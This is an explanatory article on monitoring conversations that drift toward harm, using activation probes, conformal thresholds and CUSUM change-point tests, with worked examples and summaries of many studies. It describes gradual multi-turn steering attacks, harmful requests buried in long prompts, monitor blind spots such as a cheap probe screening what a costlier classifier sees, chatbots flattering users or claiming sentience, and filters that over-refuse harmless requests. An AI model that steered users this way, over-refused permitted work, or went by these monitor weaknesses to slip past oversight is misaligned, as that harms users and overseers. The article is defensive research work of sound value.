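# Detecting conversations that drift toward harm with activation probes and sequential change-point tests

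## Conversations, activations and probes

A conversation with a language model can end in harm even though no single message in it looks alarming. In gradual steering, each request goes a little further than the last and looks acceptable given what the model has already said. Some users plan this, but it also happens without anyone intending it.

Two lines of research could help detect a conversation's drift toward harm. The first trains probes, small classifiers that convert the numbers a model computes internally while processing text into a score, with higher scores being more suspicious. A probe can produce a score at every turn, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. The second is change-point detection, the branch of statistics that studies how to notice quickly, and with few false alarms, that a stream of measurements has started to behave differently. Together they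 suggest a monitor that follows the scores through a conversation and raises an alarm when they change. It is not yet clear whether that alarm can come before the harm, or how many harmless conversations it would interrupt.

### Harm that builds up over turns

Spreading a harmful goal over several turns makes models far more likely to help with it. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) measured this effect with HarmAmp, a benchmark of 432 malicious scenarios, each with a plan that escalates in about four steps. A second language model plays the user, following the plan and adapting each message to the assistant's earlier replies. For comparison, the assistant is also given the whole objective in one message. The harm score is the percentage of conversations in which WildGuard, an automatic classifier, labels a reply harmful. On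 132 scenarios held out for evaluation, the score rose from 9.85% with a single message to 86.36% over several turns for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.76% to 42.42% for Qwen3-4B and from zero to 14.39% for GPT-5-mini.

Part of that rise is expected, since four replies give a model four chances to fail. But if each turn independently carried the same risk as a single message, Llama's score would reach only about 34% and Qwen's about 3%. The gradual build-up is the most likely explanation for the rest. All three models are small or no longer current, and the users are simulated, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this happens with today's strongest systems.

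Filters that read the text reduced harm but increased refusals of harmless requests. GPT-oss-safeguard, a safety classifier that saw the full dialogue at every turn, cut Llama's harm score to 29.55%, but the assistant then refused harmless requests in 55.48% of the benign conversations, against 8.90% without the filter. Guo and colleagues trained their own text monitor on whole conversations. It cut the harm score to 9.85% with refusals at 11.64%, but made each turn take 34% longer. The text of a conversation evidently contains usable warning signs, so a probe needs to detect harm earlier or use less computation than these monitors to be worth using.

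In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied unplanned drift. Their benchmark checks replies against a code of social behaviour, under which a model should not, for instance, flatter users unprompted or offer itself as a replacement for human company. From WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, they extracted 229 conversations of two to five turns in which the first reply followed the code and a later one broke it. They started with 55,207 conversations but filtered out most of them because the later messages were not casual chat, so the 229 cases cannot be used to estimate how often such drift occurs.

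To estimate how often models break a rule later in a conversation, the researchers continued 90 of the benchmark's opening queries on three models for three more exchanges, with a simulated user who knew nothing about the code. When the first reply had respected a given rule, the model broke that rule within the three exchanges 45.9% of the time. The per-turn rate rose from 25.6% at the second turn to 31.5% at the fourth. Ordinary chat should produce fewer violations, because the benchmark's queries tend to provoke them. Huang and colleagues also treat a violation as behaviour that earlier work links to risk, which is a weaker standard than demonstrated harm.

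*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Declarations of romantic interest and messages in which the chatbot describes itself as sentient were much more common in longer conversations, which may be a cause or a result of such messages. This kind of drift involves no adversary and may have no definite starting point, which is a problem for change-point tests because they are designed to find one.

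### What an activation is and where to read it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers, every one of which adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step at layer *l* for token *i* as

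$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

The attention term, Attn, draws on the token itself and every token before it. The MLP term, a small neural network, processes each token separately. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is an activation. Kulkarni (2026) monitored four models in *Latent Adversarial Detection*. In one of them, Gemma 3 27B, an activation has 5,376 numbers.

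A single activation can reflect a whole conversation because of attention. When a new message arrives, the model works from one long sequence containing all the earlier messages and replies, separated by special marker tokens. The activation at the end of turn *t* therefore depends on everything up to turn *t*, but not on anything later. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) points out that text an attacker adds later cannot erase the activations the model has already computed over an earlier request. Scores from successive turns share most of their input, so they are far from independent observations.

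Two probes trained on the same conversations can measure different things if they read activations at different tokens. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the markers that close the user's turn just before the model replies. Activations clustered by whether the request was harmful at the end of the instruction, but by whether the model was going to refuse at the end of the prompt. A harmful request that the model accepted therefore clustered with other harmful requests at the first token and with accepted requests at the second.

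A probe can also be applied to the tokens of the model's reply. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) processes a conversation in chunks during inference, so it can flag harmful assistance as the model produces it and stop flagging when the model safely refuses. Probing the reply can detect the assistance itself, but only once the model has begun to give it, while probing at the end of the user's message leaves time to act before the model answers.

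### From an activation to a score

The simplest way to get a score starts from a direction in activation space. Arditi and colleagues ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. When the activations come from a token after the instruction, the resulting vector is their candidate for a refusal direction, which separates prompts the model refuses from prompts it answers. Zhao and colleagues used the same subtraction at the last token of the instruction to get their harmfulness direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests whether or not the model refuses them.

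Projecting an activation onto a direction means taking the dot product of the two: multiply them number by number and add up. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with harmful requests averaging (4, 3) and harmless ones (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by that gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). Now let a conversation produce the activations (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2) over three turns:

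- turn 1: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6
- turn 2: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0
- turn 3: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4

The two group averages project to 4.8 and −0.2, with a midpoint of 2.3, so the third turn is the first to fall on the harmful side. If the third activation had been (6, −2), it would have been more than three times as far from the second as the second was from the first, but the score would have stayed at 2.0. A projection measures only movement along its direction, and this move is at right angles to it.

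A linear probe also uses a dot product, but it learns its weights from labelled examples. The usual method is logistic regression, which turns an activation *a* into a probability

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

With *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = −2.3, the three turns above score 0.15, 0.43 and 0.75. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise the sum of −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] over the examples, where *y* is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one. Confident mistakes add the most to this sum. *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) fitted such a probe to recognise attempts to extract private information from an assistant. The probe flags a prompt when the dot product reaches a threshold.

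Some probes score every token and then combine the scores. Averaging over a long input dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage, so one design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the highest-scoring tokens. The paper's best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. The work informed probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini.

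### Measuring errors and earliness

The invented conversations below have five turns each, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first score above 0.65.

| Conversation | Scores, turns 1 to 5 | Steering starts | First harmful turn | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, harmless | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 | – | – | none |
| B, harmless | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | – | – | turn 3 |
| C, harmless | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | – | – | none |
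| D, harmful | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | turn 2 | turn 5 | turn 4 |
| E, harmful | 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 | turn 3 | turn 4 | turn 5 |
| F, harmful | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 | turn 2 | turn 5 | none |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, here one conversation in three. If we count turns instead, the same false alarm gives a rate of one in fifteen, which looks much better even though the monitor is the same. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here two in three. Published figures can mix units. For example, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* reports catching 93.1% of harmful chunks at a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of benign traces, where a trace is a whole session of work by an AI agent.

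AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. If each conversation counts by its highest score, the harmful conversation scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairings in the table, all but F against B, so the AUROC is 0.89. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and found that AUROC rose with the size of the probed model, from 0.82 at half a billion parameters to 0.944 at 72 billion. The larger model also needed only about 240 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best result, compared with about 8,200 for the smaller one.

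Detection delay and lead time measure when the alarm came, which none of these numbers does. Detection delay is the time from the start of the steering to the alarm, which is two turns for both D and E. Kulkarni defines lead time as the first harmful turn minus the turn of the alarm. It is one turn for D and minus one for E, so the alarm in E came after the first harmful turn. The monitor therefore gave useful warning in only one of the three harmful conversations, despite its AUROC of 0.89. Flagging E before its fourth turn would require a threshold below 0.4, which would cause another false alarm on the last turn of C.

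Detection delay is also hard to measure in real conversations, because someone has to decide where the steering began. In Kulkarni's study, the synthetic conversations have labels for "pivoting" turns between the harmless and harmful ones, but the real conversations have only harmless and harmful turns. Measuring lead time requires less detailed labels. Das and Fioretto's ideal is a lead time of at least zero on every harmful conversation and no alarms on harmless ones.

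### Four views on how to monitor a conversation

Researchers disagree about how to use the scores. The simplest proposal is to set one threshold on harmless traffic and apply it everywhere. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) takes this approach, calibrating its classifiers, including a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4, to refuse 0.1% of ordinary WildChat exchanges.

Another approach is to add up weak evidence over turns. The statistical method CUSUM does this with a running sum that resets to zero whenever it turns negative. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simpler sum of each step's movement along a chosen direction, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a level that nearly all benign runs stay below.

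A third group of researchers wants the detector to learn the path a conversation takes. Kulkarni's probe supplements each activation with five measures of how far and how abruptly the conversation has moved, and *PsychoPass* (2026) looks for a similar geometric pattern in representations of the text.

Sceptics hold that a probe can score well overall and still not work as an alarm. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) argues that probes that rank broad sets of harmful and harmless requests well can still give overlapping scores to harmful and legitimate requests on the same subject. A threshold low enough to stop the harmful requests would then block legitimate ones too.

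## The view that one calibrated threshold is enough

Supporters of a fixed threshold would put nearly all the effort into the probe. Each activation depends on every earlier message, so a good enough probe should give a high score as soon as the conversation as a whole turns suspicious. The monitor then only has to compare that score with the threshold. On this view, a sequential test would mostly add up evidence that the activation already contains.

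The arrangement also takes little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs well under a million arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Developers say they use something similar. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which describes how the company monitors its own agents, lists activation probes as the first layer and a model-based reviewer as the next.

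### Turning token scores into one decision

A probe can score every token in a message, which may contain thousands, so the monitor needs a rule for combining the scores. The invented inputs below show how the choice of rule matters. Ordinary tokens score −1, a harmful request contains ten tokens in a row that score 3, and one technical word in a harmless question scores 4. The monitor raises an alarm when the combined score is above zero.

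| Input | Mean | Maximum | Softmax-weighted mean | Best 10-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, 20 tokens | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Same request inside 1,000 tokens | −1.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Harmless question, 20 tokens | −0.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 | −0.5 |

The mean misses the buried request, and the maximum flags the harmless question because of one word. Softmax weighting gives a token with score *s* a weight proportional to *e^s*, so high scores count far more. This catches the request among 1,000 tokens, but among 100,000 the ordinary tokens outweigh it and the result falls back to −1.0. Attention pooling also takes a weighted average, but learns the weights separately from the scores. The best window gets all three inputs right, but it would still flag a harmless passage with ten technical terms in a row and miss harmful evidence scattered thinly through a long text.

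The best rule depends on what the probe has to detect. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tests probes that look for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Attention, softmax and the plain mean worked best on six datasets that differed from the training data, while a probe on the last token alone did consistently badly. The researchers think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole text.

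Requests for dangerous instructions can take up a small part of a long input, and there the mean does badly. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained probes at Anthropic on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. Their test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 with which human testers had obtained harmful answers from a model. Judged at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, the mean probe did worse than the smallest dedicated classifier in the study, a language model that costs 0.6% as much to run as the monitored model. The researchers then kept the training method but replaced the mean at test time with the highest value of a moving average,

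$$\mathrm{EMA}_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,\mathrm{EMA}_{t-1}.$$

This probe's performance fell between that of classifiers using 2% and 9% as much compute as the monitored model. The probe itself used around 0.1%, an illustrative figure because Anthropic does not publish the model's architecture.

This average gives half its weight to the newest token, so it still behaves much like a maximum and can react to single words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) tries to correct this for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where harmless expert discussions use the same vocabulary. Its probe averages raw scores over windows of 16 tokens and trains on the mean of the eight highest window averages. A penalty applied only to harmless examples discourages isolated spikes. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe detected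 35.55% more harmful cases, in relative terms, than strong earlier probes for streaming text.

The eight windows are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem because they overlap. A token in the middle of a text belongs to 16 windows, so one extreme score can raise all eight. Averaging and the penalty therefore probably account for much of the new probe's advantage. That advantage also shrank on general high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens instead of 3,000. The new probe scored up to 1.4% below the best alternative on those conversations.

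A probe can also learn how to combine the scores. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* trains such a probe, a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters that updates a stored state at every token. Training it on labelled chunks worked better for locating the harmful part of a session, while training it on one label per session worked better for ranking whole sessions. A monitor meant to intervene in time needs to locate the harmful part, and session-level AUROC does not measure how well it does this.

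### A probe in front of a costlier classifier

A single threshold is easier to defend if crossing it only triggers a second check. In two-stage monitoring, a cheap probe examines everything and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive classifier. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost as

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{probe}} + f\,C_{\text{classifier}},$$

where *f* is the share of harmless inputs that the probe passes on. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the monitored model, the classifier costs as much as the monitored model and *f* is 5%, the total is 5.1%. In their tests, a probe as the first stage cut the cost more than tenfold with no significant loss of performance. Some combinations even did slightly better than the large classifier alone, probably because the two made different mistakes.

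The study did not test attackers who knew about the probe and tried to evade it. This matters more with two stages, because the second classifier never sees an input that the probe has scored as safe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports such a test. Its final system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a linear probe followed by a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Human testers made about 198,000 attempts to break it over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, but no method that extracted detailed answers to all eight target questions.

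During a month of real traffic, in which the system recorded decisions without acting on them, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. That stage combined the probe's score, weighted at 0.55, with the classifier's, weighted at 0.45, and would have refused 0.05% of queries. The system needed about 40 times less computation than a single classifier that examined every exchange.

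This probe's training method has a drawback for early warning. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe scores every token, so ordinary training would raise the scores of a harmless opening whenever something harmful followed. To avoid this, the Anthropic researchers average the raw scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's loss by the exponential of that average. Positions with low scores then count for very little, while confident false alarms count heavily. This suits a filter that must not interrupt too soon, but it trains the probe only weakly to detect the small signs that come before harm. A low score early in a steered conversation may therefore reflect the training method, even if the activations contain a usable signal.

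On its own, with a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat exchanges, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks in a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from human testers. This almost matched the Haiku-based classifier, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe of McKenzie and colleagues detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. They concluded that neither probes nor most of the language-model monitors could work alone where false positives directly affect users. The evidence supports using one threshold to choose what to examine next much more strongly than using it to stop a conversation.

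### Long inputs and escalating conversations

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested gradual escalation directly in their work on Gemini. They generated multi-turn attacks that begin with harmless or ambiguous questions about cybersecurity and become openly malicious, and compared these with harmless conversations that develop in a similar way. In a separate test, they hid harmful requests in very long prompts full of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. All the monitors below were trained on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but not on long prompts, except Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was only prompted to classify the text.

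| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 8.2% | 63.3% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 75.4% | 5.4% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.3% | 35.9% |
| Attention within windows, then maximum | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 19.7% | 13.5% |

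The windowed probe, which the researchers selected for further experiments, largely solves the problem of long inputs. Training an attention probe on long prompts gave a similar overall error but took 22 times as much compute. In escalating conversations, the windowed probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks, twice as many as Flash did. The moving average caught nearly all of these attacks but also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations.

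These figures are rough, since the rates for harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of one in 61, which suggests a very small test set. Some of the misses may also come from the choice of threshold, because each monitor used one threshold for every kind of input and the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They did not check whether a probe would have flagged an attack partway through, so the results don't show whether an alarm would have come in time.

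A second check also helped here. Kramár and colleagues gave the probe two thresholds, treated scores below the lower one as harmless and scores above the upper one as harmful, and sent the rest to a language model. With Flash as that model, the combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* reports newer, more encouraging results. The paper replays successful attacks by an automated attacker on Beam, a model from Reflection AI. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless sessions, the share of all attempts that succeeded without being flagged by the end of the successful turn fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. Most alarms came before the model began its answer. However, the attacker had no feedback from the probe, and for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours at least one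 successful attack still went unflagged.

### False alarms add up over turns

A threshold that seems strict for one message can be lax for a conversation. Suppose that 5% of harmless turns cross the line and that turns are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in ten turns is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

Lowering this per-conversation false-alarm rate to 5% would require a per-turn rate of about 0.5%. Anthropic's probe passed on 5.5% of exchanges, which by the same calculation would affect 43% of ten-turn conversations. That is acceptable for a first stage because the only consequence is extra computation. A final refusal rate of 0.05% would affect only 0.5% of ten-turn conversations.

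Real turns are not independent, however, so the per-turn rate alone does not determine the per-conversation rate. With a 5% rate at each of ten turns, the per-conversation rate could be anywhere from 5%, if the same conversations cross the threshold every time, to 50%, if none crosses it twice.

Supporters of a fixed threshold can reply that this is a calibration mistake that is easy to fix. They can record the highest score in each conversation of a harmless calibration set and base the threshold on those maxima. A conversation triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so dependence between turns no longer matters. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* calibrates on whole sessions because a single false flag can interrupt harmless work. With a target of 5%, its probe flagged 5.44% of harmless test sessions. *ConfGuard* (2026) made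 a similar change in a monitor for industrial maintenance. Thresholds based on single windows of sensor data missed a 5% target for wrongly rejected windows, while calibration over whole trajectories met it.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control turns this remedy into a rule with a mathematical guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for any bounded loss that never increases as a setting becomes more cautious. Here the setting is the threshold λ, and a higher threshold is more cautious about raising alarms. For harmless conversation *i*, let *Mᵢ* be its highest score and define the loss as

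$$L_i(\lambda) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M_i > \lambda,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The loss is 1 if the conversation triggers any alarm, and raising λ can only change it from 1 to 0. Given *n* calibration conversations and a target rate α, the rule chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next conversation as a false alarm. The chosen threshold, λ̂, guarantees that the next harmless conversation triggers an alarm with probability at most α if it is exchangeable with the calibration conversations, meaning that every ordering of the *n* + 1 conversations is equally likely.

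To prove this, suppose the maximum of the next conversation is known. Let λ′ be the lowest threshold that at most a share α of all *n* + 1 conversations exceed. The rule counts the next conversation as exceeding the threshold whatever its maximum, so any threshold that satisfies the rule also satisfies this condition. Therefore λ′ ≤ λ̂, and since the loss never increases with the threshold, *L*ₙ₊₁(λ̂) ≤ *L*ₙ₊₁(λ′).

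The value of λ′ depends on the collection of *n* + 1 maxima, but not on their order. Given that collection, the next conversation is equally likely to be any of its members, so its expected loss at λ′ is the average loss:

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)] \le \mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\lambda')] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} L_i(\lambda')\right] \le \alpha.$$

The loss is either 0 or 1, so its expected value is the probability that it is 1, which is the per-conversation false-alarm rate. The argument holds even if the probe is inaccurate and the turns are dependent.

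For a small example, take 19 harmless conversations with these maxima:

0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.22, 0.25, 0.27, 0.30, 0.31, 0.34, 0.36, 0.38, 0.41, 0.44, 0.47, 0.52, 0.58, 0.66, 0.81.

With a target of 10%, the rule allows one of the 19 conversations to exceed the threshold, because (1 + 1)/20 = 0.10. The lowest threshold that meets this target is 0.66, since two conversations would exceed 0.65, giving 3/20 = 0.15. For a target of 5%, none may exceed the threshold, so it rises to 0.81. Nineteen conversations are too few for a target of 1%, because even with no false alarms the rule gives 1/20, so the monitor could never raise an alarm. These thresholds control the false-alarm rate only on average over possible calibration samples. Keeping the rate below 5% with 95% confidence for the sample actually drawn requires at least 59 harmless cases, according to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*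 (2026).

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, applied the method to the same loss, using scores from external classifiers instead of probes. In one test, on multi-turn conversations in which people had tried to make a model behave harmfully, the method kept the false-alarm rate within its target and was competitive with more complicated sequential tests, but its detection rate stayed below 80%. The researchers attribute the limited detection rate to Llama Guard, which supplied the scores and was not trained for this task.

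The guarantee also depends on the calibration conversations resembling those the monitor will be used on. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of opening messages from WildChat flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Even on matching traffic, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all harmless conversations. A long conversation has more chances to cross the threshold than a short one, so users who have long conversations will tend to get more of the false alarms.

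Calibrating on maxima addresses the objection about compounding errors, but usually by raising the threshold, which delays or prevents alarms. For instance, at the threshold of 0.66, conversation F in the earlier table of invented conversations never triggers an alarm, although its scores rise for three turns in a row. A better probe might score its later turns higher, but a fixed threshold makes no use of the rise in these scores.

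## The view that weak evidence should be accumulated over turns

A running sum would have caught conversation F, whose scores were 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. This method adds up each score minus 0.3, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it exceeds 0.45. F's total reaches 0.5 on turn 5, when the harm occurs. D and E trigger alarms on the same turns as before, and the false alarm in B disappears because its single high score adds only 0.4. Settings like these are easy to find when the outcomes are already known. Change-point theory covers how to choose them in advance and how long an alarm should then take.

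### A conversation as a process to monitor

Yao Xie, a statistician at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the general case for applying this theory to language models. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that a deployed model is a dependent process, in which each prompt can depend on every earlier prompt, reply and piece of feedback. Judging replies one at a time ignores this dependence. Xie would instead compute a score *Z* after each interaction and raise an alarm at the time

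$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(Z_1,\dots,Z_t) > b\},$$

which is the first time that some statistic *W* of all the scores so far exceeds a level *b*. The level comes from a reference period in which the system behaved normally. An alarm could lead to human review, for example, or to the suspension of one feature.

Xie is mainly concerned with the whole stream of interactions with a deployed system, where a model update might change how often the model refuses or how reliable its answers are. Such a stream can contain thousands of scores, while a conversation may contain only five or ten. Xie prefers scores based on the visible record and treats internal representations as an optional refinement, because they differ between models and outsiders often cannot see them. Developers who monitor their own models can access activations, and a probe's output fits Xie's definition of a score. But the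 article is an argument without experiments, and support for the claim that accumulation can work on streams as short as a conversation has to come from the theory.

### From a likelihood ratio to CUSUM

Suppose that scores from harmless turns follow a probability density *f*₀ and scores from drifting turns follow *f*₁. The log-likelihood ratio of a score *x* is

$$\ell(x) = \log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}.$$

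It is positive when the score is more probable under drift and negative when it is more probable in a harmless conversation. Its average value after the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(f_1\,\|\,f_0) = \int f_1(x)\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,dx,$$

which measures how much evidence of drift an average drifting turn supplies. It is zero only if the two densities are the same. Before the change, the average of the ratio is −*D*(*f*₀‖*f*₁), which is negative. A sum of these ratios therefore tends to fall while a conversation is harmless and to rise once it drifts, as Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain in a survey that Yao Xie co-wrote.

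If we knew that the drift had begun at turn *k*, the evidence at turn *t* would be the sum of the ratios from *k* to *t*. Since we don't, CUSUM uses whichever starting turn gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative:

$$S_t = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{1\le k\le t}\ \sum_{i=k}^{t}\ell(x_i)\Big).$$

There is no need to recompute all these sums at every turn. A new score adds the same amount to each sum already under way, so the best one stays the best unless it has fallen below zero, in which case it is better to start afresh. This gives the recursion

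$$S_t = \max\big(0,\ S_{t-1} + \ell(x_t)\big), \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

with an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. The monitor has to store only one number per conversation.

The reset to zero keeps earlier harmless turns from offsetting later evidence of harm. In a plain sum, ten harmless turns at −0.5 each would bring the total to −5, and later evidence would have to add 5 just to return it to zero.

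Statisticians call a fixed threshold applied only to the latest observation a Shewhart chart. Xie and colleagues report that, for a given false-alarm rate, this chart maximises the probability of detecting a change at the moment it happens. It suits an attack that jumps straight to an obviously harmful request. Ignoring earlier observations hurts detection most when the change is small.

### A worked example

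Let harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and let drifting scores follow N(1,1). The log-likelihood ratio is then

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{(x-1)^2}{2} + \frac{x^2}{2} = x - 0.5,$$

so each turn adds its score minus 0.5. In this invented conversation, the drift begins on turn 4.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
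| Score | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Score − 0.5 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

With *h* = 3, the alarm comes on turn 8, a detection delay of four turns. The sum was last at zero on turn 3, so CUSUM also gives turn 4 as the most likely start of the drift, which would help a reviewer find the relevant messages.

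A fair comparison requires a fixed threshold with the same average run length as CUSUM, meaning the same mean number of turns before a false alarm when nothing has changed. CUSUM with *h* = 3 has an average run length of about 119 turns. The matching fixed threshold is 2.39, which a harmless score exceeds about once in 119 turns. The highest score in the example is 1.6, so this threshold never triggers an alarm. A fixed threshold would have to be below 1.6 to trigger one by turn 8, and it would then raise false alarms more than about once every 18 harmless turns.

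Either method can look better on a single chosen sequence. On average, CUSUM with *h* = 3 takes 6.4 drifting turns to raise an alarm, counting the turn on which the drift begins, while the fixed threshold takes 12.2.

### What it means for CUSUM to be optimal

Claims that one rule detects changes faster than another depend on which delay they measure. Let *T* be the time of the alarm and ν the time of the change. In Lorden's criterion, the delay is the worst average over all change times and over everything that could have happened beforehand:

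$$\sup_{\nu}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(T-\nu)^+ \mid x_1,\dots,x_{\nu-1}\big].$$

Here the superscript + replaces a negative delay with zero, and "ess sup" means the worst case apart from histories that have zero probability. Pollak's criterion is less pessimistic. It averages over the earlier history, given that no alarm has yet occurred, and takes the worst case only over the time of the change:

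$$\sup_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[T-\nu \mid T\ge\nu\big].$$

The review *Beyond boundaries* (2024) traces how the optimality results for CUSUM developed. In 1971, Lorden showed that CUSUM becomes optimal under his criterion as false alarms become very rare. In 1986, Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal at every average run length, meaning that no other rule with the same average run length has a smaller worst-case delay if the scores are independent and both densities are known. The reset helps to explain this result. After a harmless history, the sum is at worst zero, and from there CUSUM is as fast as if the conversation had just begun.

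Lorden's criterion is pessimistic, but it is a reasonable fit for deliberate steering. In *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008), Moustakides derives it by letting the time of the change depend in an unknown way on the observations so far. A user who reads each reply before deciding whether to push further creates this kind of dependence.

The main alternative to CUSUM is the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which adds up the evidence for every possible starting turn, where CUSUM keeps only the best. It uses the likelihood ratio itself, Λ = *e*^ℓ, and the recursion

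$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\,\Lambda_t, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

In the worked example, *R* is 1.5 after turn 3 and reaches 93 on turn 8. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) compared CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts on normal scores with a shifted mean, as in this example. CUSUM did better in the worst case, while Shiryaev-Roberts did better when it was restarted after each false alarm and the change came long after monitoring began. Conversations are short and steering can start within a few turns, which favours CUSUM.

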